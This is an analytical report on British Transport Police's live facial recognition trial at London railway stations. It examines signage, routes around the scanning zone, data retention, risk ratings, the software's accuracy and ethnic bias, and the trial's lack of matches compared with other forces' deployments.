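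Few people check a police website before going to work, so most will learn about the scan from the signs. The government's guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition*, says the police have a duty to tell people that the camera will scan their faces. BTP's posters are A1 size, about 84 centimetres by 59, with large, high-contrast lettering and a QR code that links to BTP's website. Officers nearby can answer questions and hand out leaflets.

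*Where*, national guidance from the College of Policing, says that signs should typically be reasonably accessible to children and to people with protected characteristics, such as a disability. British Transport Police (BTP) has signs only in English. It argues that posters in several languages would take up too much space, hide safety messages and slow the crowd. It suggests that people use their phones to translate the signs, but accepts that not everyone can or will. The point about space is fair for a row of extra posters, but a few words in the most common languages might fit on one. BTP has promised to keep the cameras away from international arrivals and departures at St Pancras, but that doesn't help visitors who arrive at Victoria on the train from Gatwick Airport.

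Loudspeaker announcements would reach people who miss the posters. BTP does not own the loudspeakers, so it needs the station operator's agreement, which it seeks station by station. That should be easier on the Underground, where the operator is TfL, which supports the trial. BTP also worries that an announcement would make passengers think the cameras covered the whole station.

### Another way through the station

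British Transport Police's FAQ, *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Pilot*, states that "participation is voluntary". The force's policy requires the Bronze commander to tell officers before each deployment that they have no power to make anyone cooperate in having their image captured, and that there are reasonable routes round the zone.

In its data protection assessment, British Transport Police promises that passengers can avoid the zone "without any detriment or inconvenience". In its August equality assessment, it promises only that the diversion will not be unreasonable, and acknowledges an "inherent difficulty" in giving people a meaningful way to refuse. The second version is more believable, since any detour through a busy station takes extra time, if only a minute.

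British Transport Police recommends that its staff funnel passengers, which makes a narrow passage a suitable site. But a narrow passage is also where staff will find it hardest to leave another route open.

The policy places the notices "immediately before the operational area" but gives no distance. If a commuter coming up an escalator in a crowd first sees a poster 10 metres from the zone, she has about seven seconds at an ordinary walking pace to read it, work out where the other route starts and get past the people beside her. If that route branched off at the bottom of the escalator, she would have to go back down against the flow. A poster where the routes divide would be much more useful to her than one near the cameras.

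Turning back is not an offence. An officer could ask a passenger why she turned back, and she could decline to answer. The policy gives officers no specific instruction about people who turn back. BTP could usefully add that avoiding the zone is not suspicious in itself, because a commuter who expects to be questioned for turning round may feel she has little choice about being scanned.

A wheelchair user needs the other route to be step-free and not too long. BTP's LFR team and the Bronze commander walk the route before choosing a site. Station staff advise them on lifts and rest areas, and the team films the agreed route. During visits to London Bridge in January, Network Rail pointed out that its guidance requires rest stops on diversions of more than 50 metres. BTP had already allowed for this in its plan for the station.

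But that is Network Rail's guidance, and BTP's August assessment gives no equivalent figure for TfL stations. Another step-free route can also be harder to provide at Underground stations, because there may be only one lift between the ticket hall and a platform. If the zone covers the way to that lift, BTP can keep its promise only by moving the zone.

British Transport Police (BTP) accepts that a blind passenger may walk through the zone without learning that it is there. Its August assessment lists this problem under "Unable to mitigate/residual risk". BTP puts barriers round the mast so that nobody walks into it, and posts an officer nearby to help. But the cameras may already have scanned a blind passenger by the time she meets that officer. An officer stationed further back could tell her about the zone before she is scanned.

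BTP argues that announcements might put blind people off using the station if they thought LFR covered all of it. But an announcement could say where the cameras are and how to avoid them, so this seems more a reason to word announcements carefully than to leave them out. BTP also points to the information on its website, but in June it told TfL's disability advisory group that the site only partly meets the accessibility standard it works to.

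In February, British Transport Police (BTP) marked neurodiversity, which includes autism, as not relevant to the trial. The August version accepts that the equipment, signs and officers could distress some autistic passengers, a change that seems to have come from BTP's later consultations. In response, BTP gives advance notice, offers the other route and limits the equipment's lights and sounds to about two seconds at start-up, apart from an overheating warning.

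Station staff have less choice than passengers. BTP has told the unions that it cannot rule out staff having to pass through the zone to carry out security checks.

It is unclear how well any of this worked at Victoria. The day before, Transport for London promised that the trial would take place in "signed areas", so that customers could make informed choices. It is still unknown where the signs stood, how long the detour was or whether TfL made announcements. BTP has undertaken to publish results for each deployment, including an estimate of how many faces it scanned, but not how many people took the other route. Counting those people would help, but if almost nobody took that route, BTP would still need to ask passengers whether they had known about it.

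### Covering the face

British Transport Police's *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026), which explains the law behind the trial, states that LFR gives officers no power to make people uncover their faces or remove headwear. Passengers can normally keep on a religious veil, medical mask or scarf as they walk past the cameras. They also do not have to look towards the cameras, since officers cannot require them to cooperate.

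A separate law creates an exception. Section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a police officer demand that someone remove an item they are using to conceal their identity, and refusing is a crime. The power applies only where a senior officer who expects offences has authorised it for a particular area and a limited time. BTP says it would not authorise the power solely to help LFR. But if an authorisation were already in force at the station for another reason, a passenger could not assume she was entitled to keep her face covered.

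### Why walking through is not consent

In data protection law, consent is a free and informed choice that a person makes by a clear act and can later withdraw. Walking along a corridor to catch a train does not meet that test. In its *Appropriate Policy Document* (2026), which the law requires for handling sensitive data, British Transport Police accepts that people cannot freely consent to live facial recognition because the police have so much more power than they do. The force does not ask for consent or rely on it for any part of the scheme, and relies instead on the scanning being strictly necessary for police work.

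A commuter who missed the poster has therefore not agreed to be scanned, and in British Transport Police's view she did not need to. The other route is a safeguard that makes the scanning less intrusive. The scan can reasonably be called voluntary in the sense that nobody can force her through the zone, but it is odd to say that someone who never knew about it took part voluntarily.

BTP confuses the two ideas in its August assessment, where it offers the other route to "those who do not consent" and worries that some visitors cannot give "fully informed consent". This could mislead passengers into thinking that they consented by walking through and so gave up their grounds for complaint.

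BTP asks the officers and staff who volunteer to test the system to agree to having their pictures on a test watchlist. It records their agreement and handles any request to delete their data, but it could hardly do the same for everyone at Victoria. A better route around the cameras would not satisfy the privacy campaigners Big Brother Watch (2026), who object to scanning innocent people at all.

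### What BTP deletes, and when

If a passenger goes through the zone, the system produces several kinds of data about her, which BTP keeps for very different lengths of time.

| Data | When BTP deletes it | Reasons for keeping it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Face image and template that raise no alert | At once, automatically | None listed |
| Face image and template that raise an alert | Within 24 hours of the deployment | Police records and evidence rules, or a complaint |
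| Watchlist | Within 24 hours of the deployment | None listed |
| Ordinary video from the mast | Within 31 days | Police records and evidence rules, a complaint, or approved testing |

If a passenger walked through the zone at Victoria on 11 August without raising an alert, the software immediately deleted her face image and template. The camera also recorded her as ordinary CCTV, and British Transport Police (BTP) could keep that recording until 11 September.

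If there is no alert, British Transport Police (BTP) deletes the template immediately but can keep the video for 31 days. The day before the Victoria deployment, TfL promised that people not on the watchlist would have their image "automatically and immediately deleted", and did not mention the video. BTP makes much the same promise in its FAQ, also without mentioning the video. Its trial page is much clearer because it gives both periods. In the first stage of its data protection assessment, BTP says that if there is no alert, "all related personal data is immediately destroyed", and then allows 31 days for the video. Video of a recognisable person is also personal data, so these statements cannot both be literally true.

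BTP classes the video as non-biometric because it has not been converted into a template, which a computer can compare with thousands of others almost instantly. But someone who knows the passenger could still recognise her in the video, and software could later compute a template from it. The LFR policy does not cover retrospective facial recognition, so it leaves open whether BTP may create a template this way.

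People who take the other route can avoid the scan but may still be recorded, because the camera's view extends beyond the zone. BTP may keep recordings beyond 31 days to test the LFR system, but only if it first carries out a further data protection assessment and arranges to inform the people affected.

The video is stored on memory cards that BTP says overwrite themselves every 31 days, but it is unclear how this works between deployments. Some cameras record over old footage only when the card is full, and BTP used its cameras about once every ten days in the first six months. Footage could therefore last longer than 31 days unless the system deletes files by date or staff wipe the cards.

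BTP keeps alerts for up to 24 hours to review how the system performed. If an alert leads to an arrest, the pictures may become evidence, which BTP can keep for longer. The August equality assessment still gives 28 days for matches, in replies to advisory groups from autumn 2025. That figure is probably left over from an earlier plan, because the later policy and both stages of the data protection assessment give 24 hours. BTP should correct it, especially as it has revised the equality assessment twice since the trial began.

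Quick deletion protects most people's privacy, but someone whom officers stop by mistake may find that the alert and the watchlist are gone if she asks BTP for her data a week later. BTP recognised this risk, so it briefs officers to save the data if someone asks for it at the scene, and has departments that receive written requests alert the LFR team. These steps work only if the request arrives before the data is deleted.

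### The risks BTP identified

In the first stage of the data protection assessment, BTP expected to process the data of more than 5,000 people, possibly including children. It ticked several factors that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, treats as indicators of high risk, including large-scale monitoring of a public area and "invisible processing", which means handling data that people would not know an organisation has. The operation uses signs and a bright yellow mast, but the processing is still invisible to anyone who misses the signs.

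The second stage scores each risk by adding its likelihood, from 1 to 3, to its severity, also from 1 to 3. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 4 is medium, and anything less is low. British Transport Police considered it "possible" that passengers would not be told about the processing, and "severe" if it happened:

$$2 + 3 = 5$$

That made the risk high. BTP then lowered the rating to medium, on the grounds that its signs and publicity reduced the likelihood. With the severity still at 3, a medium rating needs a likelihood of 1, which BTP's scale calls "remote". That likelihood is hard to accept when BTP acknowledges elsewhere that it may not be able to warn blind passengers. BTP also lowered its ratings for the risks of unfair processing and of keeping data too long from high to medium, again explaining only briefly that the safeguards make them less likely.

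The form requires approval from the force's data protection officer before BTP processes any data. A deputy signed off the first stage on the day BTP submitted it. In the published copy of the second stage, the boxes for the outcome, the approver's name and the date are blank. BTP may have published an unsigned copy, but readers cannot tell from it whether anyone accepted the remaining risks.

No data protection assessment revised for the Underground appears to be public. BTP updated its equality assessment after talking to TfL, so it evidently thought the move raised new questions about access. The move also raises questions about privacy, because narrower passages could make the zone harder to avoid. A revised data protection assessment could set out how BTP would keep another route open and when TfL would make announcements.

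## How accurate is the matching, and is it equally accurate for everyone?

At the threshold British Transport Police (BTP) uses, the NeoFace software very rarely wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. In the main independent test, it missed about one in five of the people on the list. BTP says the software performs equitably across ethnic groups, but the evidence for that is weaker than BTP suggests.

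### The two measures

The false alert rate concerns people who are not on the list:

$$\text{false alert rate} = \frac{\text{false alerts}}{\text{faces processed}}$$

The true recognition rate concerns people who are:

$$\text{true recognition rate} = \frac{\text{passes by people on the watchlist that produce a correct alert}}{\text{all passes by people on the watchlist}}$$

If ten people on the list each walk past once and the software correctly flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90%.

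British Transport Police (BTP) can work out the false alert rate from an ordinary deployment, because the software counts the faces and staff check the alerts. BTP defines two versions of this rate in its policy. The "system" rate counts every false alert, while the "operational" rate leaves out those that the operator dismisses. Quoting the operational rate as the software's accuracy would be misleading, because it partly depends on the operator's judgement.

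The true recognition rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows when the software misses a wanted person walking through the zone. BTP therefore puts volunteers from its own workforce on a test list, the "Blue Watchlist", and sends them past the cameras at the start of a deployment. It knows how often they walked through, so it can count the misses.

Suppose ten volunteers walk past twice each and the software recognises them 16 times out of 20 (invented figures). The measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A test of that size would reveal a badly aimed camera, but it would be too small to show whether the software recognises Black women less often than white men.

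BTP's policy also presents the volunteer tests as a check on bias, but because the volunteers are on the list, the tests can't show whom the software wrongly picks out, only whom it misses. BTP would need to send people who are not on the list past the cameras about 300,000 times to see one false alert at the Met's recent rate.

Raising the threshold improves the false alert rate and worsens the true recognition rate, because it cuts both false alerts and correct ones.

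### One record, very different error rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's LFR raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time, as the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports. The ten false alerts give two error rates:

$$\frac{10}{2{,}077} \approx 0.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0003\%$$

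About 1 alert in 208 was wrong, which is the rate an officer needs when deciding whether to trust an alert. A passenger wondering how likely she is to set off a false alert needs the rate per face, which was only about 1 in 300,000.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. If one person in a crowd of 300,000 sets off a false alert and the software also finds 200 wanted people, 1 alert in 201 is wrong. If it finds only one wanted person, half the alerts are wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that BTP had one false alert from more than 500,000 faces. This was BTP's only alert, so all of its alerts were wrong even though its rate of false alerts per face was lower than the Met's.

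Press reports do not always make clear which rate they are giving. The local news site South West Londoner reported that the Met's false alert rate had fallen from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Both figures are shares of alerts. The 2020 figure may come from very few alerts, since 87.5% is exactly seven in eight.

The table puts the figures for false alerts per face on one scale.

| Source of the figure | One false alert in | False alerts per million faces |
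|---|---|---|
| Guideline in BTP's policy | 1,000 faces | 1,000 |
| Mansfield's estimate at a threshold of 0.60, watchlist of 10,000 | 6,000 | About 170 |
| Mansfield's estimate at 0.60, watchlist of 1,000 | 60,000 | About 17 |
| Figure BTP quotes from the Met | 230,000 | About 4 |
| The Met's record for 2024–25 | 300,000 | About 3 |

In its FAQ, British Transport Police (BTP) writes that about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" by the Metropolitan Police (the Met) were incorrect. This makes sense only as a rate per face scanned. As a rate per alert, it would be wrong by a factor of about a thousand. BTP doesn't give the period or the calculation, but the figure would fit about 13 false alerts in three million faces. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave a similar number of false alerts, 12 in a year, in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

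Under BTP's policy, the false alert rate "should be" 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios, but this is not a strict limit. The College of Policing uses the same figure in its national guidance. It is now a very loose standard, since it would allow 500 false alerts in 500,000 faces. It also matches what earlier versions of NeoFace achieved in the Met's trials of 2016 to 2019, so it may be out of date. With a guideline of, say, 1 in 100,000, BTP would know much sooner that something had gone wrong.

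Doubling the length of the watchlist roughly doubles the false alert rate. Twice as many passers-by should produce about twice as many false alerts, but the rate stays the same unless crowding affects the pictures. BTP's policy says the rate depends greatly on the number of people processed and less on the length of the watchlist, but the College makes that point about the number of false alerts, not the rate.

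### The 2023 test

The main evidence on NeoFace comes from Tony Mansfield's study at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. Mansfield calls the software NeoFace V4, while BTP's equality assessment says the study tested M40, so these are probably two names for one product.

In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76 mixed with the crowds at five police LFR deployments. Three were in Oxford Street, one was at Piccadilly Circus and one was in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers came from agencies that supply film extras, and the under-18s were police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk through the zone, recording about 4,000 passes.

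The volunteers were not on the watchlists the police used that day, because adding them would have interrupted the operations. Mansfield ran the recorded video through the software later. To measure recognition, he put the volunteers' pictures on a test list. To measure false alerts, he compared the volunteers with about 178,000 custody images of other people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

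No police force had used a list anywhere near that long. Mansfield chose it because false alerts are so rare that a normal list would have produced almost none to study. He then scaled the results down. At a threshold of 0.60, the false alert rate was 0.25% with the full list, so for a list of 10,000, which is 17.8 times shorter, he estimated

$$\frac{0.25\%}{17.8} \approx 0.014\%$$

The next table gives his results at the standard settings for detecting faces. The last three columns show how many volunteers in each ethnic group the software wrongly matched at least once.

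| Threshold | True recognition rate | False alert rate (178,000 images) | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People often quote a recognition rate of 89% from this study. Mansfield got that figure at a setting of 0.60 by letting the software use lower-quality face images, which also raised the false alert rate to 0.30%. The 1 in 6,000 figure in the earlier table also comes from those settings.

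Even the 79% at BTP's threshold may be too high for real suspects. Mansfield compared the volunteers with good photographs taken within a day or two of their walks, while a custody image may be years old. He asked the volunteers to make sure they walked through the zone and not to look down at their phones. All five days were bright and sunny, and none of the tests took place inside a station. But the software may have done slightly worse than it would on a live feed, because the saved video was compressed.

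The cameras also needed careful setup. In Cardiff, they failed because of the heat, and staff installed a replacement without the usual adjustments. The software then recognised far fewer volunteers until Mansfield changed the settings to accept smaller faces seen from a greater angle.

Mansfield's estimates fit poorly with the Met's later record. POST gives the Met's threshold as 0.6. At that threshold and with a list of 10,000, his estimate would mean about 500 false alerts from three million faces, but the Met reported ten. The Met may have used a higher threshold. The test may also have overstated the problem, because all its false alerts came from a few volunteers who were unusually easy to mismatch. Or the Met may have missed some false alerts, or counted the same passers-by several times in its total of faces.

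### Why 0.6, and why 0.64?

NeoFace has a default threshold of 0.60. Mansfield recommended staying at or above it where possible, because below it false alerts became more common and affected Black volunteers significantly more often than others. At 0.56, the software wrongly matched about 20% of Black volunteers, 8% of Asian volunteers and 2% of white volunteers.

British Transport Police (BTP) chose a higher threshold, 0.64. In its August equality assessment, BTP explains that this is above the level at which the test found equitable results, and that it wanted to exceed the minimum requirements. This is a sensible choice when nearly everyone who walks past is innocent. But for every hundred times someone on the list walks past, the software misses about six more at 0.64 than at 0.60, which BTP's explanation does not mention.

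BTP also told outside advisers that the test had identified settings that "eliminated" false alerts. This was true of the video tests, but in a separate test with still photographs, Mansfield found that two strangers scored 0.653, which would have raised an alert at BTP's threshold of 0.64. The volunteers also included identical twins, whose pictures scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, about as high as two pictures of one person. The threshold would therefore not prevent false alerts for someone whose identical twin is on the watchlist.

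### Ethnicity, sex and age

If the software recognises Black women less well, a wanted Black woman is more likely to walk past the police unnoticed, but if it raises more false alerts for Black women, an innocent Black woman is more likely to have to explain who she is.

At 0.60, with the setting that allowed poorer pictures, the software recognised Asian volunteers on 91% of their passes, white volunteers on 89% and Black volunteers on 86%. It recognised men on 90% and women on 87%. None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could reasonably explain them. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, against 90% for everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above Mansfield's 5% cut-off for significance, so it would be unwise to treat the result as evidence of no difference.

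Accuracy varied more clearly with age. The software recognised volunteers under 21 on 84% of their passes and those over 42 on 93%. But most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who attended on the busiest day in Oxford Street, so crowding may explain much of the gap. On that day, the software recognised volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres on 77% of passes and taller volunteers on 91%, probably because the crowd hid shorter people from the cameras.

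British Transport Police responds to the age finding by telling authorising officers to consider crowding and the number of under-20s on the list when they think about the minimum threshold. But its policy already fixes the threshold at 0.64. If an officer lowered it to catch more young suspects, innocent passengers would set off more false alerts.

BTP overstates one of the findings when it says that both measures were equitable between ethnic groups at thresholds of "0.6 and above". Mansfield said this only about false alerts. For recognition, he gave results by ethnicity only at 0.60, and warned that the differences between groups could change at other thresholds. His study therefore doesn't show whether the software recognises wanted people of different ethnicities equally well at 0.64.

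### Was the test large enough?

The criminologist Pete Fussey argued that the sample was too small to support the Met's claim that there is no bias at 0.6 or above, as Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported. The Met says the study found no statistically significant bias at those settings. That does not really answer Fussey, because a study with a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

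At 0.60, with the setting that allowed poorer pictures, the software wrongly matched seven volunteers: four Asian, three Black and none white. White volunteers made up about 45% of the three groups. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white was

$$0.55^7 \approx 1.5\%$$

This exaggerates the evidence a little, because the white group was singled out after the result was known. Mansfield reported that the imbalance was not significant. Still, it is hard to be confident from the seven that the risk was equal.

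Mansfield classed the software as equitable at a threshold of 0.64 because it produced no false alerts for anyone. But it could have produced none among the 111 Black volunteers even if it wrongly matched as many as 2.7% of Black people with someone on a list of the size used in the test. The test therefore could not show that the rate was the same for each group. The Met's record suggests that the real rate with ordinary lists is far lower than 2.7%.

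At a threshold of 0.64, the software probably still makes this kind of mistake more often with Black and Asian faces, but so rarely that few people of any ethnicity are affected. The pattern at lower thresholds suggests this, as does the score of 0.653 in the photograph test, which involved a Black woman. Mansfield wrote that if settings allow more false alerts, those alerts are likely to fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that he told MPs much the same about low thresholds, but said he believed that the police did not use them.

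Big Brother Watch (2023) interpreted the study as confirming significant race and sex biases that police could reduce by adjusting the software's settings. The results support this for race at low thresholds but give little support for sex, since at a threshold of 0.56 the software wrongly matched 16 women and 17 men. The Minderoo Centre, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, welcomed the improvement in accuracy and the independent testing, but wanted more work on fairness, transparency and accountability.

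### Eight of the Met's ten false alerts

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people the Met's system misidentified in 2024–25 were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested no one. Shaun Thompson's longer stop, in February 2024, came before this period.

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the figure "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small, that the imbalance was not statistically significant and that it would keep the matter under careful review.

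Ten false alerts is a very small sample, but whether it is statistically significant that eight involved Black people depends on who walked past the cameras. If every face were equally likely to trigger a false alert and 40% of the faces were of Black people, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. That 40% is well above the Black share of the population in any London borough. If half the faces were of Black people, it would happen about 5% of the time. The Met should publish the comparison behind its claim that the result is "not statistically significant", because the claim is hard to accept without it.

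### The algorithm, the watchlist or the crowd?

Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the algorithm is biased. Face-recognition software tends to confuse people who look alike, often people of the same sex and ethnicity. The number of false alerts in a group therefore depends on how many of its members walk past, how many similar people are on the watchlist and how often the software mistakes one for the other.

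In this invented example, the software confuses people only with others in their own group. In each pair of figures, the first is for group X and the second is for group Y.

| What differs | Passers-by | Watchlist images | False matches per 100 million comparisons | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 and 100,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The crowd | 400,000 and 100,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
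| The watchlist | 100,000 and 100,000 | 4,000 and 1,000 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| The algorithm | 100,000 and 100,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |

The last three rows all give the Met's ratio of four to one. If the watchlist or the algorithm is the cause, each person in group X runs a higher risk than each person in group Y. If the crowd is the cause, the risk per person is the same, but more people in group X are exposed to it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the related point that the choice of where to use LFR can affect marginalised communities unequally even if the technology is not biased.

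In Mansfield's study, the group most at risk of a false alert depended on the watchlist. He estimated false alert rates for two imaginary lists, one of 10,000 people with the demographic mix of the Met's arrests and one of 1,000 people with the mix of South Wales Police's arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, Black women faced the highest risk with the Met's list, about 1 in 920, compared with 1 in 5,800 for white men. With the South Wales list, white men faced the highest risk, about 1 in 32,000, and the risk for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. The software and the volunteers were the same in both cases. Some of these estimates come from very few errors, so the order of the groups matters more than the exact figures.

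To separate the causes, a police force would need to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimate that of the crowd. BTP's Silver commanders are already supposed to review each list's make-up before a deployment. For the crowd, staff could count people in short samples of the video, as NPL's staff did in 2022 to estimate numbers, though judging ethnicity by eye would give only a rough estimate.

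### Newer tests of this and other software

BTP also cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body. In a 2019 study, NIST could not detect a demographic difference in false matches for one NEC algorithm, NEC-3. In April 2025, NEC announced that it had come first in a NIST test with still images of 12 million people, with an error rate of 0.07%. These results reflect well on NEC, but companies regularly submit new algorithms, and BTP doesn't show that it uses either of the ones tested. Still images are also much easier to match than faces on a crowded concourse.

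The most worrying recent results are for different software, a Cognitec algorithm that police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it and found a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to the technology news site DIGIT. POST reports a rate of 9.9% for Black women at a threshold of 0.8. Cognitec's and NeoFace's scores are on different scales, so that threshold cannot be compared with BTP's 0.64.

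The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about this bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to the department's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. BTP's trial may occasionally use a picture from that database, but NeoFace does the matching, so these error rates do not apply to passengers at Victoria.

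In March 2026, National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported on another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, using the same 2022 pictures and video it had used for Cognitec. It is unclear whether anyone has used this material to test the version of NeoFace that BTP now runs. NPL could presumably test that version at 0.64 and report recognition rates for each ethnic group without filming anyone again.

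## What did the trial produce?

In the first six months, the cameras scanned more than half a million faces at main-line stations and found nobody on the watchlist. The software raised one alert, for the wrong person. The Met's cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about the same number of hours and with slightly fewer faces scanned, so bad luck cannot explain BTP's result. The most likely explanation is that very few of the people on BTP's lists walked past. To rule out that the software missed them, BTP would need to publish its tests with volunteers.

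### The count from February to September

By 24 June, BTP had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to a story in the newspaper Metro repeated in Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). On 18 August, BTP told Jaffer that no alert had yet "resulted in a confirmed match".

The Guardian published fuller figures at the end of September. According to McKay's (2026) account of them in *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations*, BTP carried out 18 deployments from February to July and scanned more than half a million faces, still with only the one alert. The cameras had therefore scanned roughly another 170,000 faces since the June count without raising an alert.

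It is unclear whether officers stopped the passenger who set off the false alert, though BTP's records should show it.

These totals do not include the Underground, because they end in July and the first Underground deployment was at Victoria on 11 August. BTP made its statement to Jaffer a week later, so there was presumably no confirmed match during that deployment. The statement does not rule out a false alert.

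### Arrests that did not come from the cameras

BTP told Jaffer that officers had made 13 arrests during the deployments, for offences including theft, public order offences and breaches of criminal behaviour orders. It also said that officers had identified four people wanted by other forces, but did not make clear whether the 13 arrests included them. In a later statement quoted by McKay, BTP added assault and possession of an offensive weapon to the list of offences, and said that officers had found people sought by the courts.

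BTP rightly leaves all of these arrests out of its LFR results because none came from a match, but they are still useful evidence about the cameras.

BTP lists only its own suspects, so the four people wanted by other forces could not have set off an alert unless BTP wanted them too. Their cases show that wanted people were at the stations while the cameras were running, and that the cameras might have detected some of them with a wider list.

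The arrests for breaching criminal behaviour orders are more awkward for BTP, because the software may have missed some of these people. Courts impose the orders on persistent offenders, and an order can qualify someone for the watchlist. If a person arrested for a breach was on that day's list and had walked through the zone, the software missed them. But they may have been left off the list or never entered the zone. BTP could find out by checking each arrest against the list and the video, which would be little work for so few people. It would have to check the list on the day or rebuild it later from crime records, because it deletes each list within 24 hours.

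### What it cost

Carter gives the cost as £320,786 for equipment hire and police staffing. For 18 deployments, that comes to

$$\frac{£320{,}786}{18} \approx £17{,}800 \text{ each}$$

or about 64p for each face scanned. McKay also reports "nearly 100 hours of officers' time". That is only about five and a half hours per deployment, and each deployment needs several officers, so the figure is probably the time the cameras were running. If so, an hour of scanning cost about £3,200.

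The total may overstate what LFR added to BTP's spending. BTP uses LFR only alongside existing operations, so some of the officers would have been at the station anyway. But the total covers hire and staffing, and may leave out the months of planning, legal work and consultation. A permanent scheme might cost less per deployment, since BTP could buy the equipment and use it more than three times a month.

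The cameras led to no arrests, so a cost per arrest cannot be calculated. Officers made the 13 arrests without the cameras' help, so dividing the bill by 13, which gives about £24,700 per arrest, would be misleading.

### How much can half a million faces show?

One false alert is too few to measure the false alert rate closely. If the true rate were 1 in 90,000, BTP would have expected between five and six false alerts, and the chance of getting one or none would have been about 2.5%. If the true rate were 1 in 20 million, the chance of getting even one would also have been about 2.5%. Any rate between those two fits the result reasonably well. The Met's rate of about 1 in 230,000, which BTP quotes in its FAQ, is well inside that range, so the trial gives no sign that the software makes more false alerts in stations than on the street.

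The absence of correct alerts is more informative. Suppose each face has the same small chance $r$ of producing a correct alert. The chance of getting none from 500,000 faces is then about $e^{-500{,}000r}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$e^{-500{,}000r} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{500{,}000} = 6 \text{ per million}$$

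At 95% confidence, deployments like these produce fewer than about six correct alerts per million faces. This calculation slightly overstates the trial's precision, because the number of faces is an estimate and a commuter who passes the mast in the morning and evening presumably counts twice.

### Croydon, Manchester and Western Australia

The Met's pilot in Croydon, south London, is a close comparison because it was similar in size and also lasted six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, later received a two-year prison sentence. The title of the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, almost the same as BTP's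 figure. Croydon also had one false alert, the same number as BTP's trial, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

At Croydon's arrest rate, BTP would have made about 184 arrests from scanning 500,000 faces. Even at a hundredth of that rate, the chance of making no arrests would have been only about 16%.

The table also includes some ordinary deployments from the Metropolitan Police's record for January and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

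| Operation | Faces | Length of watchlist | Arrests from alerts | Arrests per 100,000 faces | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTP, 18 main-line deployments | Over 500,000 | Typically several hundred to a few thousand | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | New list for each deployment | 173 | 37 | 1 |
| Met, four high-street and town-centre deployments, 6 and 8 January | 60,990 | About 16,800 | 15 | 25 | 0 |
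| Manchester city centre, four deployments, December and January | 73,718 | About 9,000 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| Manchester Airport, 14 January | 12,113 | 9,169 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Several differences between Croydon and BTP's stations should have led to more arrests in Croydon. The Met chose Croydon for its high crime rate and had used LFR there before. More than 60% of the people it arrested had committed their offences in Croydon, so the Met was looking for local offenders on their own high street. The Met can also add people wanted for crimes anywhere in its area to its watchlist, while BTP is limited to its own cases.

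The equipment also differed. The Met fixed its cameras to existing street furniture at the north and south ends of the high street, and operators watched the feeds remotely. Two cameras at the ends of a street may be harder to avoid than one mast on a concourse. But both forces made a new list no more than 24 hours before each deployment, so out-of-date lists are unlikely to explain the gap.

Manchester Airport is a better comparison for a railway terminus, since most people there are travelling. On 14 January the software raised two alerts there, both correct, and one led to an arrest. The next day it raised none in six hours of scanning against a list of 9,257 people. The four city-centre deployments produced 40 correct alerts in total. Two days at one airport are not much evidence, but they suggest that transport sites produce fewer matches than shopping streets, though not necessarily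 none.

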